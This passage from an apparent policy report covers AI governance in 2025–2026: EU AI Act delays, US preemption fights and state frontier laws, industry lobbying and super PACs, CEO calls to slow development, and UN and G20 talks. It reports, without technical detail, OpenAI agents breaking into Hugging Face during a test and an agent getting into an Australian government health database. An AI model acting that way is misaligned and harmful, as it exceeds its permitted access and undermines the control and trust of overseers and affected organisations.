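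Most of these threats concerned social media and competition law. The letter against the code of practice is clearer evidence of pressure on the AI Act itself. Still, a threat to one industry can affect rules for another, because the Commission negotiates trade for all 27 countries. A government might give up some AI rules to protect car makers that depend on American buyers. According to LobbyControl, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine on Google under a competition law in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

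As at the Bonn summit of 1978, the foreign demands had domestic support. Many European companies and some governments wanted a weaker AI Act, and American threats gave them another argument. The US government would have had little to complain about if the EU had exempted American companies, which suggests Washington was mainly defending those companies' interests.

### The Digital Omnibus

At the end of October 2025 the Commission still said it would not "stop the clock" on the Act, Kroet reported. Three weeks later, on 19 November, it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Technical standards for these rules were late, and the Commission wanted the rules to start only once the standards or other guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028.

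Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, had asked for something similar, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026). They wanted at least twelve months between the publication of standards and the start of the rules, with no final deadline. Meta wanted the EU to pause the whole Act. The Parliament and the Council instead turned the Commission's final deadlines into fixed dates. This gave companies the longest delay the Commission had offered, but the rules will start then even if the standards are late again, unless the EU amends the law a second time.

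The EU had to hurry, because most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI changes from the rest of the package to meet this deadline. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before it. The main changes were these:

| Part of the Act | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
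| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative AI already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

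The delay will permanently affect some products. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start can usually keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff in using AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and moved AI in machinery to a separate law.

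Developers of general-purpose models got no such relief. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the law as a general pause, and notes that it gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI products, including inspections of companies and daily penalties. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December the Commission was reportedly planning its first formal investigations. The postponed rules mostly concern everyday uses of AI, so the delay had little effect on the part of the Act that most resembles proposals for a frontier AI treaty.

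### Late standards, slow growth and lobbying

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to governments that had not yet set up enforcement authorities. Both problems were real. The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for instance, but a company selling software to detect tumours needs to know how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. Standards supply these details, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies. Without them, each company would have had to guess, and regulators in different countries might have disagreed.

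The Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, its second missed deadline for that guidance, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Officials said they needed more time to take account of comments from interested groups, so companies may have contributed to the delay just by commenting.

Fear of slow growth was another cause. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, cited the AI Act in an influential report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. That November EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution", and from February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages to loosen existing laws. Their subjects include farming, chemicals, defence and cars, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Technology companies cannot have caused all of this,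 and the AI Act would probably have come under review even if they had lobbied much less.

The evidence that lobbying influenced the omnibus is mostly circumstantial. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl matched parts of the Commission's proposal, often closely, with earlier requests from technology companies. But companies and officials may have reached the same conclusion because the standards were late. The comparison also concentrates on requests the Commission granted, while Meta complained that the package fell "significantly short" of what it wanted. Attendance at the five workshops that helped the Commission prepare the omnibus is more telling. According to LobbyControl, 114 of the 138 participants represented companies and nine represented civil society.

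Late standards would probably have forced some delay even without lobbying. But they don't explain why the law set the longest delay on offer or loosened rules that did not depend on standards. Business pressure and worries about growth probably mattered more in those decisions. Lobbying also had limits, since the rules for general-purpose models, which the companies with the largest budgets develop, stayed on schedule.

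### The Brussels effect

Supporters of the Act hoped it would influence AI far beyond Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to other countries without a treaty. Companies may follow a European rule everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, and other governments may copy the law. The EU's data protection law of 2016 spread in both ways. If the AI Act did the same, it could partly replace an international agreement.

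Whether a company follows EU rules worldwide depends largely on the cost of maintaining a separate European version of its product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying costs a developer €30 million if it changes only its European product and €50 million if it changes the product everywhere. If maintaining a separate version costs another €40 million, the developer saves €20 million by complying everywhere. If it costs only €10 million, complying only in Europe is cheaper.

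Companies can easily vary some AI products by region. They can switch off a chatbot feature for European users or release it there later, and in 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Safety work is harder to vary by region, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe has also tested it for everyone else. The leading American companies' signatures on the code of practice are therefore some evidence of a Brussels effect. But several of these companies had safety policies before the code existed, so the EU may have caused only part of their current safety work.

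Other governments have copied the Act selectively. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has duties for "high-impact" AI that resemble the EU's high-risk rules, but its maximum fine is only about $20,000. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) found that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, borrow selectively from rival systems and try to mediate between them. A country that wants access to both American and Chinese technology has good reason to avoid adopting anyone's rules in full. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) considers experimentalism, in which governments try different rules and revise them as they learn from one another, as an alternative account of the Act's influence.

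The postponement makes the high-risk rules less attractive to copy, since no government can yet see how they work in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote Politico as saying that Washington is now "setting the pace on deregulation in Europe". That is an exaggeration for frontier models, because the EU kept its rules for them and some American states have since passed their own.

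Opponents of the Act predicted that strict rules would drive companies out of Europe. In a 2022 survey cited by Tran, half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16 percent said they were considering either giving up AI development or moving abroad. The survey took place two years before the Act became law, and start-ups that were considering a move might not actually move. Those that did would still have to comply with the Act if they served European customers.

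## AI companies and lawmakers in the United States

Several American AI companies accepted the EU's code of practice before the United States had any general law on frontier AI. The lack of such a law limits what the country can promise other governments, because a treaty would need Senate support and domestic law to make the companies comply. In 2025 and 2026, Congress argued mainly about whether to override state AI laws. Meanwhile, the heads of several AI companies began asking for regulation, while some of their executives and investors funded a campaign to keep it light.

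### What a president could sign

A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which normally requires votes from both parties because no party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, even if they object for different reasons. Some might object to foreign inspectors in American data centres, while others might expect China to cheat.

Barack Obama avoided this vote on the Paris Agreement by relying on existing law, but little existing law covers frontier AI. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A future president who promised other governments regular reports on frontier training might have to rely on the same law, and a successor could end the reports just as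 quickly.

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so for now the first obstacle to a treaty is the administration rather than the Senate. Even if a later president signed one, negotiators from other countries would have reason to doubt that ratification would follow, because the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. Several Republican governors had objected to it as an intrusion on their states. This argument, which American politicians often use against international bodies, succeeded here against the federal government.

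Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order. The order, dated 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told officials to recommend a national standard to Congress. Because Trump could not repeal state laws by order, he needed Congress to override them or judges to find that they conflicted with the Constitution or existing federal law.

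Later proposals offered more regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would freeze some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft's "duty of care" would generally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

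| Proposal | Rules for developers | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | None | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Audits of four frontier developers twice a year | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models | Federal law would override them |

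The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, satisfied few people. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would still have required more frequent audits than any state does, so preemption would not always have meant weaker rules for frontier developers.

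Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December, Congress had still passed no law in response to the companies' calls for regulation that autumn (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats won control of the next one (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so they will decide which bills reach a vote, though Trump can still veto any that pass.

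### What the states passed anyway

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to report critical incidents within 15 days and to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and reduce severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

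Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

These laws probably affect the whole country. About a fifth of Americans live in the three states, and, as with the Brussels effect, a developer has little reason to write a separate safety framework for Texas. Companies that dislike state rules therefore want Congress to override them, rather than avoid those states.

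But the laws are mild. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the act covers, far below the EU's maximum of 3 percent. The version New York's legislature first passed set the maximum for a first violation at $10 million. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The states passed binding rules despite the industry's opposition, but only after dropping some of the provisions companies disliked most.

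State laws also cannot replace an international agreement, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. They could still help a president negotiate one. If American companies already undergo audits in Illinois, they would have to change less to comply with an international agreement that required audits, and senators would have some evidence of what the audits cost.

### Lobbying and the argument about China

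AI developers only recently began lobbying regularly in Washington. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million in 2024. Anthropic and Meta often wanted opposing policies, so the companies did not lobby as a bloc.

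One of the industry's main arguments is that regulation would help China. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It argued, among other things, that a patchwork of rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous for that lead. In 2023 he had himself suggested to the Senate that an agency license such models.

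The argument is much stronger against rules that delay development than against those that require disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company produces a new generation of models every 180 days, and a law makes it wait 75 days after each one before starting the next. In two years it would complete just under three generations instead of four. A Chinese company without such a rule could catch up. Publishing a safety framework might take up some lawyers' and researchers' time without delaying any models.

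This objection would not apply to a treaty that also bound Chinese companies, if the United States could check that they complied. A company that still opposed such a treaty would probably be protecting its own freedom to operate.

### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Companies and their investors also tried to influence who writes the laws. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but must not coordinate its spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

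Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network supported candidates from both parties.

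Leading the Future also wanted to make an example of lawmakers who pushed for state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Its main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. The news site The Intercept put the total for this race at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of what the two networks spent on all the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

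Bores, an author of AI legislation, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat might still frighten other politicians who don't want to face $8 million of hostile advertising, but Illinois enacted its audit law the following month.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks became more cautious after a bipartisan backlash. It found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says these transfers broke disclosure rules. In South Carolina, two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

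Donors can easily make such spending look effective by supporting candidates who would win anyway. If a network backs nine candidates in safe seats and one who loses a close race, it can claim a 90 percent success rate without changing any result. The contributions may still buy goodwill from the nine winners.

The losses are hard to interpret too. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but Democrats did well generally that year. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but many of them were worried about electricity bills and water and would not necessarily support a treaty on frontier models. Altman concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left after the election.

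### What Amodei and Altman asked for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed increasingly strict AI rules during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which need official approval before they can carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test large models for their ability to assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that would accelerate the other dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

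Amodei had previously asked mainly for transparency. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless work while missing the most important risks. Anthropic had found the same problem with its own voluntary policies. The company supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Amodei had mixed feelings about the stricter SB 1047.

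On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the creation of its successors and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits and that governments try to coordinate with China.

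The second step is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei therefore wanted a waiver from the US government, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. That month the US government made "super intelligence" its official name for all AI, including systems that do not surpass humans.

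Amodei and Altman returned to the subject on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's role in improving itself, and a slower pace overall. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training as well as releases, because only a law could make every company comply.

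Altman and Brockman published a different proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as an agreement among AI laboratories, whereas Amodei wanted Congress to act.

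OpenAI's proposal called for "evolving limits". Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian education researcher commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this was a fancy way of saying that there would be no limits. The objection has some force, since a limit that rises whenever companies approach it would not slow them down. An evolving limit would matter more if companies had to prove their safeguards to someone who could refuse permission.

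### Comparing the requests with the lobbying

Anthropic's political activity mostly matches what it asks for in public. It supported three state laws that apply to its own models and backed the network that wanted stronger safeguards. It also took some costly steps on its own, pushing back its release schedule and delaying work on its next model by six weeks.

OpenAI's record is less consistent. Brockman signed the call for limits four weeks after an election in which he was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network that wanted light regulation. A company can reasonably want both national limits and an end to conflicting state rules. Altman and Brockman also argue that competition gives people choice and keeps power from becoming concentrated, which could explain why they support a few limits but oppose heavy regulation. But Leading the Future spent money to oppose an author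 of a law that mainly required disclosure. Brockman may have changed his mind, and his donations before the next election will be better evidence of whether he has than his signature.

Other technology executives have supported regulation without committing their companies to a particular law. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Vice President JD Vance has said the companies are begging for regulation, but TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that nobody seems willing to slow down.

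David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves. He wrote that large developers could absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that build small custom models could not. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million.

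A size threshold would solve much of this problem. New York's law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and the testing in Amodei's June proposal would apply only to models above a set level of computing power. The burden would be greatest for companies just above the threshold. Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, so a threshold that protects start-ups leaves some risks uncovered.

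The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different objection. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An equal slowdown would help it keep its lead. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to design the rules, but a weaker reason to reject them, because a rule can benefit a company and still reduce the danger.

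### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter rules in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, in the older sense of AI that surpasses humans, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

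The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objected that the ban would cover systems already in use. A ban that applied only once a system surpassed humans might come too late, but one triggered by earlier warning signs may prohibit useful products. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

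Amodei rejects any halt to development. He considers it infeasible and thinks it would deprive people of medical and economic benefits, or let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The last objection applies mainly to a ban by the United States alone. Sanders and Casar could answer that a country that had restricted its own companies would have a strong reason to seek the same restrictions abroad, and its companies would have a reason to help. But Chinese developers would gain time while the United States and China negotiated.

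The ban would probably also need some Republican support, since most bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A narrower law limiting AI self-improvement has more potential supporters, because Amodei wants such limits too.

### How much power do the companies have?

Chesterman argues that the greatest barrier to coordinated action on AI is the shift of power from public to private hands. The few firms that develop frontier models also control most of the computing power and cloud services those models depend on. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

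Chesterman thinks states still have some power. American export controls, for example, have restricted access to advanced chips. But he notes that how states use this power changes with the government. Biden's administration adopted export controls on some models' weights in January 2025, and Trump's declined to enforce them. The Trump administration later arranged for officials to examine frontier models before release, but made the process voluntary and kept its benchmarks secret.

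Governments may also be reluctant to use the power they have. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) draws on research in international political economy to argue that states often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by constraining them. The United States, for instance, preferred to let private companies run the internet and use the resulting flow of information to increase its own power. On this view, both Washington and the AI companies benefit when it refuses to regulate them, so its refusal does not mean that the companies have defeated it.

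Reis thinks employees could provide some of the missing restraint. In 2018 Google workers pressed the company to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now want their companies to stop training new models. Skilled researchers have influence because they are hard to replace, but those who object most strongly may resign and leave the decisions to others.

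The US government and Anthropic clashed over whether a private company could limit the military's use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

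Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

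The dispute is evidence against a simple version of Chesterman's thesis. Officials were able to punish one of the world's leading AI companies and turn to a competitor. A government with that much influence over its suppliers could probably also have demanded stricter safety tests. The United States therefore lacks binding federal rules more because of political choices than because the government is unable to impose them.

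Yet Anthropic still decided what to build and when to release it. The government could withhold contracts, but it could not easily replace the company's researchers or make them build a different model. Anthropic kept its limits and continued to release new models, so the thesis holds better for development than for military use.

The case also shows why companies' voluntary limits are a poor substitute for law. When Anthropic tried to limit how the US government used its model, the government penalised it. Other countries that relied on an American company's promises would have to consider whether Washington would let the company keep them.

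## The UN dialogue on AI and the rival American and Chinese coalitions

Governments that depend on American or Chinese AI have little influence over either country's laws, so many of them want international rules they can help to write. They have pursued such rules at AI summits since 2023 and, since 2025, through a UN scientific panel and a UN forum open to every member state. The United States under Donald Trump rejects global governance of AI, while China supports a leading role for the UN. Each country leads its own coalition, and by August 2026 the US State Department had drafted a letter telling other governments to choose between them.

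### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits. Three more summits followed, and each produced another non-binding text.

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | Notable refusals |
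|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers |

In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the agreement. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made separate voluntary safety commitments.

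The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little about national security.

The United States signed again in New Delhi, where the text relied on voluntary initiatives and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The later summits attracted more signatures partly because their texts committed signatories to less on frontier models, the subject the first summit was held to address.

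### What the UN bodies may do

The UN General Assembly created the two bodies through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, much as the IPCC does for the climate, but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss cooperation and share what they have learned, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*.

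The United Nations' July 2025 draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, limited both bodies to non-military AI. When the General Assembly opened the Dialogue that September, delegates kept to social, economic and scientific questions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. This left autonomous weapons to the separate talks in Geneva and excluded much of what drives competition between the United States and China.

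The General Assembly cannot impose obligations on states in this field, and it gave the panel and the Dialogue no power to make rules, inspect companies or punish violations. If the Dialogue led to a proposal for binding rules, governments would still have to negotiate a treaty and ratify it. The UN Security Council can issue binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

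The United States nevertheless opposed the panel in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American vote suggests an objection to the UN having any role in AI. Fear of losing the race with China can hardly explain it, because the panel does not restrict any company or reveal any secrets.

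On 21 September the panel published a useful brief on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes the brief as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The panel responded to the incident in about two months, while the IPCC takes years to complete a major assessment. However, the panel had to rely on what others had disclosed because it cannot require a company to hand over records.

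### What Geneva produced

The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. The Dialogue's main product was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published on 8 September. They wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and emphasised protecting children, among other themes.

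The summary contains no commitments, and governments did not have to sign it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder. Before the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the next co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings", which would still fall well short of a treaty.

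The governments' statements suggest why progress will be slow. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and those of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, but the bloc as a whole evidently would not adopt its view. EJIL: Talk! also found that the statements offered little on where governments could deal with threats to peace and security.

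The theme with the widest appeal was access to AI and the skills to govern it. An agreement on access might lead to training, shared computing power or money for poorer countries. It would not by itself restrain frontier developers, but it might give poorer countries a reason to support restraint later.

### Trump at the General Assembly

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and more safeguards. Less than an hour later, on 22 September, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. In the same speech he said, "There is no global government," according to IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026).

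Trump also compared warnings about AI to warnings about the climate, saying they came from "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, adds that Trump thought whoever mastered AI first would win, and that he refused to stifle something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. But he conceded that "we have to be careful".

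The comparison is wrong about the climate forecast. Trump was referring to a 2018 UN report, which said the world was about 12 years from passing 1.5°C of warming. Borenstein points out that the report predicted more dangerous weather, not that everyone would die, and that the world has warmed by about 0.45°C in the past 12 years. Trump was also wrong about who is worried about AI, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who are not climate campaigners, had called for a slower pace that month.

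A better version of Trump's argument would be that governments should not accept large burdens because of predictions nobody can test. That is a fair objection to rules based on forecasts about superintelligence, but a weaker one to rules for reporting and investigating incidents, because AI agents had already broken into a company's systems two months earlier.

The day after the speech, France chaired a Security Council meeting on frontier AI, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. Australia's prime minister disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accepted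 that governments should talk but said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### What the United States asked of the G20

Three weeks before Trump's speech, the United States had hosted ministers from the G20 group of large economies in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. American officials asked them to avoid creating new AI rules or regulatory bodies. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that these goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology executives addressed the ministers. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

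The ministers endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which ask governments to fund basic research, help companies commercialise it, and "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes him calling it "a historic moment of unity".

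The ministers probably agreed so easily because the wording permits almost anything. The EU could say that general-purpose models raise novel problems and keep the AI Act, while the United States could cite the same sentence against the Act. American officials can still quote the text whenever a government proposes a new regulator.

The administration had not settled its own policy. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reports that the administration had finished but not published a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. It was also debating a new oversight body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. David Sacks, an outside adviser, told the ministers he opposed a new regulator. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should rule out an institution that Washington was considering for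 itself.

### China's support for the UN

China presents itself as the defender of the UN. At Chapel Hill, its vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, said the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to the Chinese news report *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (Yicai, 2026). He also called for a fair system of global governance with broad support and defended open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

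In July China had founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founders. Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims are broad, and none would require a Chinese developer to delay a model.

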